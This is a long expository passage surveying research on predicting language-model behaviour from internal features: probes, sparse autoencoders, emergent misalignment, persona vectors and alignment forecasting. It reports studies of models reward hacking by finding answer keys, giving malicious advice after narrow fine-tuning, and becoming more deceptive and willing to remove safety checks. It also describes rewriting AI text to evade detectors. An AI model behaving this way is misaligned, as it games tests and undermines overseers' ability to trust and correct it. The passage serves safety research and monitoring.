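Most studies report *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random prompt with the behaviour than to a random prompt without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Suppose three prompts with the behaviour score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.5 and 0.2. The prompt with the behaviour scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

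AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would leave it at 0.83. It would change the *calibration*, which is how well the scores work as probabilities. If a classifier is well calibrated, the behaviour occurs on about 70% of the prompts to which it gives a 70% chance. Calibration isn't enough by itself either. If a model refuses 10% of all prompts, a forecast of 10% for every prompt is perfectly calibrated but doesn't distinguish between prompts.

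Neither number shows what happens when the behaviour is rare. Suppose a behaviour occurs on 1 in 1,000 prompts, and a classifier catches 95% of cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of the other prompts. On 100,000 prompts, we would expect:

| | Behaviour occurs | Behaviour doesn't occur |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 95 | 999 |
| No alarm | 5 | 98,901 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are correct. On a test set with equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, 99% of the same classifier's alarms would be correct. For half of the alarms to be correct in ordinary use, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.1%.

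Probabilities learned on balanced data need a similar correction. A score of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. If the behaviour actually occurs on 1 in 1,000 prompts, we divide these odds by 999, which gives a probability of about 2%. Such a classifier can still help choose which prompts a person should check, since a flagged prompt is almost 90 times as likely as an average one to produce the behaviour.

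### Whether the model recognises a name

An early study of features that predict behaviour looked at *hallucination*, in which a model makes up facts. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and discarded all other names.

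For each feature, they measured how often it fired on the last token of known and unknown names, and took the difference as its *separation score*. They then looked for features that separated the two groups well for all four types of name. In Gemma 2 2B, the best "known" feature fires on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and the best "unknown" feature fires on "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men". They also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. As they had expected, the "unknown" features fired more often on these and the "known" features less often.

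The features also affect the model's behaviour. In the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, adding the "unknown" direction made the model decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, and removing that direction from the model's weights made it decline far fewer. Adding the "known" direction could make it invent facts about a player who doesn't exist. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The added vectors were about twice as long as the residual stream vector, so the experiment provides little evidence about their effects at ordinary strengths.

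A forecaster can treat the "unknown" feature as a warning that the model lacks the facts, but can't tell from it whether the model will say it doesn't know or make something up, since chat models do both. The "known" feature has a similar limit, because a model can recognise a name and still get a particular fact wrong.

### Whether an answer will be right

Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, tried to predict errors directly. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on about 14,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and used half of the questions to find features and half to test them. They measured a model's uncertainty by the entropy of its probabilities for the four answers:

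H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

The entropy is 0 if one answer gets all the probability and about 1.39 if all four get the same. They called the quarter of questions with the lowest entropy confident and the quarter with the highest uncertain. They then sorted features into three groups:

- Uncertainty features are more active on uncertain right answers than on confident right ones.
- Incorrectness features are more active on confident wrong answers than on confident right ones.
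- Confounded features meet both conditions.

Patel and colleagues found 700, 255 and 102 of these in Llama. The incorrectness features predicted errors hardly better than chance. When the team ablated them one at a time, accuracy stayed almost unchanged for 68% of the 137 tested in Llama and 42% of the 195 tested in Gemma. Some may not track errors at all, because the team tested thousands of features at the 5% significance level without correcting for the number of tests. When they used a looser definition of confidence, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features stayed in that group.

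Ablating a single uncertainty feature in layer 31 lowered Llama's accuracy by 10 percentage points. Ablating 55 of the confounded features together raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut the average entropy from 0.82 to 0.21. A model that gives one answer a probability of 96% and splits the rest evenly has an entropy of about 0.2. This isn't clearly an improvement, because Llama became far more confident while getting hardly any more answers right.

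The confounded features were the best predictors. A classifier using just three of them, from layer 18 of 32, reached an AUROC of 0.787 in predicting whether Llama would be right. The entropy of Llama's final answer did slightly better, at 0.805, and doesn't require a dictionary. The features' main advantage is that they are available before the last 14 layers run.

Patel and colleagues also used the classifier to decide when Llama should abstain. Keeping only answers with a predicted chance of at least 60% of being right raised accuracy from 62% to 81%, with 53% of questions still answered. About two fifths of the withheld answers would have been right. When Llama could choose "I don't know" as a fifth option, it did so on 9% of questions, and accuracy reached only 64%. Abstaining whenever the entropy is high would be a tougher comparison, and the AUROC for entropy suggests it would work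 about as well as using the features.

Their results for five different cut-offs also make it possible to check calibration, by working out Llama's accuracy between each cut-off and the next:

| Predicted chance of being right | Questions | Llama's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Below 30% | 728 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 904 | 36% |
| 40–50% | 867 | 45% |
| 50–60% | 813 | 51% |
| 60–70% | 706 | 59% |
| 70% or more | 3,003 | 87% |

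The classifier is therefore well calibrated on new questions from the same exam. This may not hold on other kinds of question, and all the tests were multiple choice.

Combining features helps because each one contains little of the information. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 small, no single feature explained as much as 6% of the variance in whether answers were correct, while linear probes explained over 35%.

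### Features against probes on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues made the broadest comparison between features and simpler classifiers. They used 113 datasets, with tasks such as identifying whether a headline was on the front page or whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Most of these tasks concern the text rather than the model's behaviour, but predicting behaviour also depends on reading such information from the activations. They used the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and repeated the main tests on Llama 3.1 8B.

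The team imagined a practitioner who has five standard methods, including logistic regression and a small neural network, and picks the one that does best on validation data. They then added feature classifiers to the options and checked whether the practitioner's test results improved. Comparing the best feature classifier directly with the best alternative on the test data would have favoured whichever side had more versions to choose from.

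With up to 1,024 training examples per dataset, the practitioner picked features on 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average AUROC fell slightly. The team had expected features to help more when data is poor, because a classifier restricted to meaningful concepts should be less likely to fit noise. But features gave no meaningful average gain with as few as two training examples, or when only 5% of examples belonged to one class. Features also did worse than logistic regression when the team randomly flipped up to half of the training labels.

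The team had also expected features to help under distribution shift. On eight datasets, they changed the test prompts, for example by translating them or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Overall, logistic regression performed better than features on the changed prompts. In one dataset, the task was to tell whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". A single feature did this with an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French, because it doesn't fire on the French phrase. Its label, "mentions of living rooms", doesn't indicate this limitation.

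Features had done slightly better in a 2024 study by Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic, which used max-pooled features to detect biology-related misuse. Kantamneni and colleagues found that max-pooling raised the share of datasets on which features beat last-token methods from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the share fell to 8.7% when they also improved how the alternatives combined tokens, by using a probe that learns which tokens to attend to. According to *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, early gains for features repeatedly disappeared during the project once the team found a strong enough baseline.

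### Harmful requests behind unfamiliar jailbreaks

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested features on one safety problem, detecting harmful user requests. Some requests included a *jailbreak*, which is text meant to get a model to comply when it would normally refuse. Requests were labelled harmful or not regardless of whether the model complied, so the test did not measure how well features predict refusals.

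The team trained classifiers on 4,046 prompts from two public datasets, one harmful and one harmless. For the shifted test, they used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks that the classifiers had not seen. They also included harmless prompts that contained a harmful request but only asked for something innocent, such as repeating the text in capital letters. A classifier that relied only on dangerous words would get these wrong.

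An ordinary linear probe at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B reached an AUROC of 1.0 on the original data and 0.999 on the shifted data. No single feature could fit even the training data. A classifier with about 20 features was nearly perfect on new prompts from the original sources but noticeably worse than the probe on the shifted data. Training the dictionaries further on real chat data closed only about half the gap.

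Part of the reason is that a dictionary discards information. If e is the reconstruction error, a linear probe with weights w computes

w·x = w·b + Σᵢ fᵢ(w·dᵢ) + w·e

A linear classifier that reads every feature can reproduce everything except the error term, and one that reads only 20 features also loses most of the sum. Smith and colleagues measured the effect of losing the error term by training a linear probe on the reconstructions. With the original dictionary, AUROC fell by 0.002 on the familiar test data and by 0.048 on the shifted data, where the share of pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from about 0.1% to about 5%.

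The team had hoped that losing information would help by removing misleading cues and leaving the real concept. They suggested several reasons why it didn't. "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the dictionary may lack some of the concepts it needs. A dictionary may also represent misleading cues just as well as useful ones, in which case choosing a few features doesn't protect against them. The team couldn't tell which explanation was right and suspected a mixture.

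After these results and similar ones from other groups, they gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, but still thought dictionaries could help investigate unexplained behaviour. Both studies support using a linear probe, though, when someone already knows what to predict and has labelled examples.

### Finding cues that nobody specified

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept these results but argue that they concern only known concepts. A researcher has to think of a concept, such as harmful intent, before training a probe for it. A dictionary provides thousands of candidate features that nobody had to name in advance, and the researcher can search them for those that predict the outcome. In one of their examples, features showed that headlines expressing surprise attract more readers. When a model fails for no obvious reason, a forecaster could similarly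 check which features are more active on the prompts where it fails.

Features can also expose faults in the training data. Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best features for separating harmful from harmless prompts represented question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a classifier could have scored well by using punctuation. The team removed such differences before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe as well.

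Kantamneni and colleagues found something similar in a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, where a feature for full stops reached an AUROC of 0.82 because the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in one. They then showed that this could be found without a dictionary, by running an ordinary probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text. The probe also responded most strongly to punctuation. A labelled dictionary makes the search more convenient and can separate cues that a probe mixes together.

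In October 2026, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied this to detectors of AI-written text, which teachers and editors may use against people who have no way to check them. They max-pooled features from four layers of Gemma 2 2B and had a language model label each feature and test the label. They kept only features whose labels predicted activation levels with a correlation of at least 0.7, and trained a logistic regression on these. Anyone who questions a decision can then see the features behind it. The table gives AUROC on text from the training source and on two other test sets:

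| Detector | Same source | COLING test set | RAID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B | 0.998 | 0.856 | 0.936 |
| Statistics of writing style | 0.819 | 0.777 | 0.775 |
| Features, original dictionary | 0.952 | 0.882 | 0.930 |
| Features, dictionary adapted to the task | 0.969 | 0.953 | 0.945 |

Features lost a little accuracy on familiar text, but with the adapted dictionary they did best on both of the other test sets. This seems to contradict the earlier results, but the baselines don't include a linear probe on the original Gemma's activations, the method that beat features in the earlier studies. Features taken from the fine-tuned Gemma also generalised poorly, so the advantage may come from using the original model and not from the dictionary.

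The evidence that the detector can be audited is stronger. On a set of peer reviews, every trained detector was almost perfect, which suggested that the data contained an easy clue, and the features revealed several. One feature, for double colons after bold headings, fired in 54,293 reviews by GPT-4o and 11 by people. The person running the detector can decide whether to allow such a clue.

Dugan and colleagues tested whether the listed features drive the decisions by having a language model rewrite AI texts to remove them, while changing less than 30% of the words. After three rounds, between 60% and 100% of the texts passed as human. General instructions to sound more human worked on at most 8.7% of texts. The labels were less reliable than expected from their scores. In an informal check, about half described their feature almost perfectly, while the others tended to be too broad.

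### Predictors taken from the mechanism

All these classifiers choose features by how well they separate the training examples, so they can select features that accompany the behaviour without causing it. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, argue that predictions on new prompts are more reliable if they use the parts of the activations that produce the answer. They start from a hypothesis about how the model solves a task, rather than from a dictionary, and find where the model holds each intermediate result.

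One of their tasks asks whether an item's price lies between two limits. A correct solution has to work out whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. To find where Llama 3 8B holds such a result, they search for a small set of directions, the rows of a matrix Q, and use them to combine the activations from two prompts:

h′ = (I − QᵀQ) h(first prompt) + QᵀQ h(second prompt)

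This replaces only the part of the first prompt's activation that lies along those directions. Training adjusts Q until the model's answer changes as the hypothesis predicts.

*Counterfactual simulation* predicts whether the model will answer a new prompt correctly. It copies the relevant part of the new prompt's activation into the activations for several prompts that the model has already answered correctly. If the answers to those prompts change as they should, the model has probably computed the intermediate result in its usual way, so its answer to the new prompt is probably right.

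They tested it on five tasks and ten kinds of shift that lowered the model's accuracy. Here are three of them, with AUROC before and after the shift. In the second task, the model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something:

| Task and shift | Output probabilities | Probe on last token | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price range, different currency format | 0.79 → 0.63 | 0.96 → 0.63 | 0.91 → 0.86 |
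| Who receives it, different language | 0.94 → 0.77 | 0.82 → 0.61 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| MMLU, added distracting text | 0.81 → 0.77 | 0.80 → 0.69 | 0.79 → 0.81 |

The probe was excellent on the original price questions but not much better than chance when the currency format changed. Counterfactual simulation's performance dropped far less, and it gave the best forecasts on eight of the ten shifts.

Much of the improvement must come from testing the directions by intervention, not just from finding the right location, because an ordinary probe trained on the directions in Q also fell from 0.96 to 0.69 on the price task. Some early-layer directions with strong effects were poor predictors, probably because the model computes those intermediate results whether or not it answers correctly.

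The method requires several extra runs of the model for each forecast and a good hypothesis about how the model solves the task. On the original MMLU questions, which have little in common except their format, it did no better than the output probabilities. It would be hard to write down a comparable procedure by which a model flatters a user or refuses a request. But the results suggest preferring dictionary features whose ablation changes the behaviour over those that merely differ between the two groups of prompts. Evidence from Patel and colleagues' incorrectness features is consistent with this, since their predictions were weak and most of the features had no effect when ablated.

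### Catching reward hacking

A model is *reward hacking* when it gets a high score on a task without doing what the task was meant to measure, for example by finding the answer key. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports this behaviour in 50% to 96% of runs across combinations of three large open models and three agent benchmarks. Its definition is broad and includes reasoning about hidden tests and reproducing a memorised solution after the model was told not to.

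The interpretability company looked for an internal signal of this behaviour. It took the difference in average activations between simple synthetic coding examples instead of using a dictionary. Drechsel and Herbold found this kind of direction best at detection. To see what the direction represents, the researchers looked for the internet text that activates it most. One passage describes computers designed to do well on speed tests instead of being fast in general, and another describes a program that cheated by hiding information it would need later. These matches with unrelated text suggest that the direction represents something more general than bad code.

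According to Goodfire, the resulting probes work well on data they weren't trained on and catch cases that language models miss when reading the agent's reasoning. False alarms are also less of a problem when hacking is this common. With hacking in half of all runs, 99% of the alarms from the classifier in the base-rate example would be correct.

These probes read activations while the agent is working, so they can be used to stop a run in progress but don't predict from the task alone whether an agent will cheat. They may also be unnecessary when the cheating is obvious. *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* describes an experiment in which a simple check of the output could confirm most of the hacks that emerged in training, and the subtle ones for which a probe would be most useful almost never appeared.

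## Predicting what fine-tuning will change

The classifiers in the previous section all predict the behaviour of a model that already exists. Fine-tuning produces a new model, and features might help at three points. Before training, researchers can use features to predict what will change. During training, they can watch for features that become more active before evaluations detect any misbehaviour. After training, they can compare features in the two models to find out what changed. The best-known results come from comparisons after training, so the researchers already knew the outcome when they chose the features.

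### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Broad bad behaviour caused by training on narrow bad data is called *emergent misalignment*.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the experiment to bad advice in eight fields, including health and car maintenance. For each field, GPT-4o wrote correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to 6,000 questions. All the datasets of wrong answers caused broad misalignment, and the correct ones didn't. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones, so a dataset that looks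 less harmful isn't necessarily safer.

Good behaviour before fine-tuning is also weak evidence that a model will behave well afterwards. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) took four models with different pre-training and fine-tuned each on three datasets of bad advice. All four became misaligned on every dataset, including models that had behaved much better beforehand.

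### The toxic persona feature

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause in a dictionary of 2.1 million features for GPT-4o's middle layer. They had trained it on text from GPT-4o's pre-training and used it for the model both before and after fine-tuning. On 44 prompts that tend to bring out misaligned answers, they computed for each feature

change = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

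They averaged the changes over nine misaligned models and kept the 1,000 features with the largest increases. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each feature and selected the ten that produced the most misaligned answers while keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less.

The most effective of the ten, named the "toxic persona" feature, activates on quotes from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a role. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment. Many of the other nine features relate to sarcasm. Strengthening one of these sarcasm features caused factual errors, while strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal advice but no more factual errors.

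The team's explanation is that a model learns to imitate many characters during pre-training, including bad ones. A bad character is more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens that character and its other behaviour. The steering results fit this account, though they don't show how fine-tuning strengthens the feature.

The change in the toxic persona feature also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. But the team chose the feature after the fact, using models they knew to be misaligned and prompts they knew would reveal the misalignment, so perfect separation on those prompts is little evidence of how well the feature would detect a new problem.

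Another ranking didn't use the 44 prompts, only how feature activations changed on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. Someone who didn't know about the misalignment could have found them by reading 100 labels, but would have had to guess which features mattered, because the steering test that singled them out depends on knowing what misbehaviour to measure.

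### Whether the feature gives early warning

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect answers to test whether the toxic persona feature could give early warning of misalignment. The feature was already substantially more active when 5% of the data was incorrect, while misaligned answers appeared only at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code.

Each mixture produced a separate model, so the experiment shows that the feature responds to smaller amounts of bad data than the evaluation does. It doesn't show that the feature increases earlier within a single training run, which a developer would need in order to stop the run in time.

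It's also unclear whether the signal at 5% was a correct warning. Those models gave no misaligned answers on the evaluation, so either the evaluation missed some misalignment or the feature gave a false alarm. Another experiment supports the idea that the evaluation can miss misalignment. GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests scored 0% on the main misalignment evaluation, even though the toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained not to cheat. Other tests showed that the cheating model was more deceptive and more willing to remove safety checks. This is one encouraging case, but the study doesn't measure how often the feature becomes more active in models that turn out to be harmless.

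### The same pattern in open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (August 2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They compared two fine-tuned versions of a model, one trained on good advice and one on bad advice in the same field, rather than the model before and after fine-tuning. This largely cancels out feature changes that come only from training on a lot of text about that field, such as medicine.

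Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation were more active in the misaligned versions, and features for refusal and for being an AI assistant were less active. The team read the labels of the features that had changed most and picked about 30 candidates per model. About 20% of these caused misalignment when strengthened. Strengthening one feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning on bad advice.

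To check that the labels helped, they also steered three of the models with random features from the same shortlists. With each feature at its best strength, steering with the hand-picked features produced misaligned answers 2% to 5% of the time on average, compared with at most 0.2% for the random ones. The size of a feature's change did not correlate with the effect of steering it, so a large increase is a reason to test a feature but is not evidence that it drives the behaviour.

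### Crosscoders and features that only look new

Both studies used dictionaries that researchers had trained without the fine-tuned models, so anything those models had newly learned might have no feature of its own. A *crosscoder* avoids this by learning one dictionary for both models at once. Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder computes a single set of feature activations. Each feature has one direction for each model:

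x̂(old) = b(old) + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ(old)

x̂(new) = b(new) + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ(new)

If a feature's directions for the old and fine-tuned models have similar lengths, both models use it. If its direction for the old model has a length near zero, fine-tuning seems to have created it.

The original training method used an L1 penalty on both lengths:

λ Σᵢ fᵢ(‖dᵢ(old)‖ + ‖dᵢ(new)‖)

Barez and colleagues report that this penalty can make shared features look new. One cause is shrinkage, which reduces a feature's strength by λ/2 in each model separately. Suppose a feature has a strength of 0.4 in the old model and 2 in the new one, and λ is 1. The loss is lowest at strengths of 0 and 1.5, so a feature that fine-tuning merely strengthened seems to exist only in the new model.

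The penalty also doesn't stop a crosscoder from splitting a shared feature in two. A feature with a strength of 2 in both models adds 2 + 2 = 4 to the penalty. Splitting it into two features, one for each model, also adds 4, but each feature then looks exclusive to its model.

Replacing the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features, corrects this. The weaker direction no longer shrinks to zero, and splitting a feature uses up two of the allowed active features instead of one. Some false positives remain, because fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction. Barez and colleagues say that current dictionary methods can't distinguish a rotated feature from a new one, so they advise treating any feature that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis. They also describe a method that needs no activations, in which a language model compares the two models' answers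 and summarises the differences. It matched a dictionary-based method on many measures.

### The training algorithm matters too

The same data can change a model differently depending on the training method. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) used six algorithms to train three small models on versions of one dataset of human preferences. They then trained linear probes to distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones.

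The probes did better on models fine-tuned with KTO or GRPO than on the original models. They did about as well with PPO and SimPO, but with DPO and ORPO they did worse in two of the three models. The team used crosscoders with some features forced to be shared, and found that DPO tended to rotate shared features while ORPO weakened them. ORPO also damaged one model, reducing its score on a chat benchmark from 6.33 to 2.12.

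These findings describe finished models, so they are not predictions by themselves. The team also trained its sparse autoencoders on only 200,000 tokens, compared with billions for the dictionaries described earlier, so the results from them are weak evidence. Still, the probe results suggest that a forecast needs to account for the training algorithm and the original model as well as the data.

### Traces that make test models too easy

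Researchers usually test model comparison on *model organisms*, which are models that someone has deliberately given an odd behaviour, normally by fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, show that these models are unusually easy to read. They took 33 of them and ran each one and its original on 10,000 ordinary web texts. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference

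δ = h(fine-tuned) − h(original)

over all the texts. The texts had nothing to do with the fine-tuning, but the average difference still revealed its subject. One model had learned to give risky financial advice. When the team added δ to its activations and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about tripling the risk to make returns. An agent based on GPT-5 that had access to such results was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models. It was over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

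The team suspects overfitting. If every training example is about finance, the model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards finance on all text. Consistent with this, removing the shift made the models worse on their fine-tuning data and better on unrelated text. The training that turns a text predictor into an assistant covers thousands of subjects, so a constant shift would help much less. A method that works on narrow test models may therefore fail on a real assistant.

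Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace in these experiments, but later work found that it doesn't do so reliably. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small models harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever the subject was military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that each habit appeared about equally often under every method. They made eight comparisons using a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the habit harder to find in two comparisons, made it easier to find in two, and made little difference in the other four.

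Two more realistic methods had a clearer effect. Models that learned the habit during their original preference training were often among the hardest to read. So were models that learned it by imitating the answers of another model that already had it. For these, the activation reader identified the habit 16% of the time, compared with 41% for models trained directly. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the team left them out of the main results. The models had only about a billion parameters, so the results may differ for larger ones.

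The persona-features studies also used short, narrow fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this and knowing what misbehaviour to look for made their task relatively easy. After longer and broader training, the toxic persona feature might not be among the features that change most.

### Persona vectors and data screening

A forecast is most useful before training, while the developer can still change the data. One approach uses *persona vectors*, which are directions for character traits. Unlike the toxic persona feature, they don't come from a dictionary. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that the process needs only a plain-language description of the trait, such as "flatters the user". An automated procedure then produces activations with and without the trait, and the persona vector v is the difference between their means.

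To screen a training example, the developer measures how far its activations differ from the model's own along this direction:

projection difference = (h(training answer) − h(model's own answer)) · v / ‖v‖

Suppose a flattering training answer has a projection of 5. If the model's own answer to the same prompt has a projection of 1, the difference is 4, and training on the example would push the model towards flattery. If the model's own answer also has a projection of 5, the difference is zero, because the model already flatters users to that degree. According to the textbook, this comparison catches examples that language-model content filters miss. But the developer has to name the trait in advance, so the method can't reveal a trait that nobody thought to check.

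Text can also strongly activate a harmful feature without teaching a model the harmful behaviour. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for those that most activated the features behind emergent misalignment, and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents didn't reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content did after a language model rewrote it as questions and answers. Screening by feature activation alone would therefore have raised false alarms about the original documents.

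The difference could come from the question-and-answer format or from the text being written by a language model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for the format in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They fine-tuned models on human-written answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Both the highest-rated and the lowest-rated answers caused broad misalignment, and the lowest-rated caused more.

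### Features that forecast preference training

A dictionary can help find changes that nobody has named. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) applied one to preference data, which pairs a chosen answer with a rejected one for each prompt. DPO trains a model to make the chosen answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. If a feature fires more often on chosen answers than on rejected ones, DPO should make it fire more often in the model's own answers.

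To avoid problems with feature splitting, the team grouped features that tend to fire together. For each pair of answers and each group, they computed

score = share of the group's features that fire on the chosen answer − share that fire on the rejected one

They then sorted the pairs by subject and compared the average score within each subject with the average for all other pairs. This removes differences that appear throughout the dataset, such as chosen answers being longer.

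The team made these forecasts for Llama 3.1 8B and Dolci, a public preference dataset, then trained the model and measured how its answers changed. The forecasts explained 90% of the variation in how much each feature group changed (R² = 0.9). A second version predicted changes for particular kinds of prompt and reached an R² of 0.58. Its prompt groups often made up only about 0.1% of the data, which may be too little to change the model noticeably.

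The features also indicated that Dolci rewards compliance with some unsafe requests. After DPO, the model did score worse on a safety test. In one example, it added disclaimers but followed an unsafe request that the earlier version had refused.

These scores use only the data and the old model, so they are genuine predictions of what training will change. The team measured the changes on prompts from Dolci itself, so the high R² shows that the model learned what the dataset rewards, but not how that generalises to unfamiliar prompts, which is the difficult part in emergent misalignment. The team also chose the most striking behaviours to report, so their examples don't show how often such predictions are wrong.

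### Simulating the training

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, try to forecast generalisation by imitating the effect of training. They run the old model on the training data, average the activations for the last token of each example, and add this average to the model's activations on test prompts:

h′ = h + α × average(training data)

The resulting answers are the forecast. The method takes about a fifth of the computing time that fine-tuning does. The team tested it on datasets that make a model prefer something they never mention. The table shows how often Qwen3 14B named each target as its favourite animal, place or leader:

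| Target | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The first two forecasts are close. The third has the right direction but is far too low, and the fourth has the wrong direction. Guessing a moderate increase every time would have done about as well. The forecasts were also partly fitted afterwards, because the team tried values of α between 0 and 8 and reported the best result. In real use, nobody would know the best value until training was over.

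Zhang and colleagues tried to predict which questions a fine-tuned model would answer badly. They measured the original model's activations on each test question along 150 random directions, then fitted a regression from these measurements to the fine-tuned model's alignment score on that question. On questions left out of the fitting, the regression explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores. The original model's activations therefore contain some information about which questions the fine-tuned model will answer badly. But fitting the regression requires the fine-tuned model's scores on other questions, so developers can't use it before fine-tuning.

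### Forecasts from reading the data

In September 2026, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, published the largest test of forecasts before training, and their method uses no activations at all. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as flattery and deception, with multiple-choice questions. The task is to predict whether a given model will show significantly more of a given misbehaviour after training on a given dataset. Their forecaster combines four numbers in a logistic regression:

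- how often this misbehaviour increased in other training runs
- how coherently the data pushes towards it, as judged by a language model that reads the dataset
- the highest such score for any of the misbehaviours
- how often the model already misbehaves in this way before training

They fitted the regression on 12 weaker models and tested it on five stronger ones and on new datasets. It reached an AUROC of 0.801 and a Brier score (the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, 1 or 0) of 0.134. Misbehaviour increased in about 22% of test cases, so forecasting 22% every time would score about 0.17. Language models given only a description of the case and some of the training data did much worse, with AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65.

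The regression relied mostly on the third number, the strongest push towards any kind of misbehaviour. This fits the persona explanation, in which bad data of one kind strengthens a character that also misbehaves in other ways. The model's behaviour before training was a poor predictor on its own, with an AUROC of 0.410, which is consistent with Tice and colleagues' result that well-behaved models are still vulnerable.

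The team fitted the forecaster without using the test outcomes, so this is much closer to a prediction in advance than the persona-features result. However, the test covered only datasets of 1,000 examples, most of which were designed to cause misbehaviour or had bad examples added. Models may also behave differently in open conversation than on multiple-choice questions. When the team used the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from ordinary chat data, models trained on the filtered data usually did better on the multiple-choice questions, but a test with longer conversations showed no clear benefit.

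Chen and colleagues couldn't test the method from Wang, Xu and colleagues on the same cases because it needs access to activations, and many of the models in their tests are proprietary. On open models, researchers could add feature scores like those from Bhalla and colleagues to the regression as a fifth input and see whether the forecasts improve.

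## Testing whether access to features improves a forecast

Chen, Lee and colleagues forecast the effects of fine-tuning fairly well without examining any model's internals. To test whether features can improve on such methods, researchers have to compare two equally capable forecasters on outcomes that neither has seen. One forecaster has access to features, and the other reads only prompts and outputs. In a large test of this kind from August 2026, features didn't help.

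### What a fair comparison needs

Both forecasters should get the same cases, the same amount of time or computing power, and the same chance to practise. They should record a probability for each case before they see the outcome. Some of the behaviours should not have been used to choose the features or tune the method.

The score should also reward honest probabilities. A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they really believe. The Brier score has this property. If a behaviour has a true probability of q and the forecaster reports p, the expected score is

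q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

which is lowest when p = q. AUROC isn't proper, because it depends only on the order of the forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster who reads only the prompt gives a behaviour a 60% chance, and one who also sees the features gives it 80%. If the behaviour occurs, their Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.04. If it doesn't, they are 0.36 and 0.64. The features therefore improve the average score only if the behaviour occurs in more than 70% of such cases. Small gains take many cases to detect. If the difference between the two scores has a standard deviation of 0.2, an average gain of 0.01 needs 1,600 cases to reach twice its standard error.

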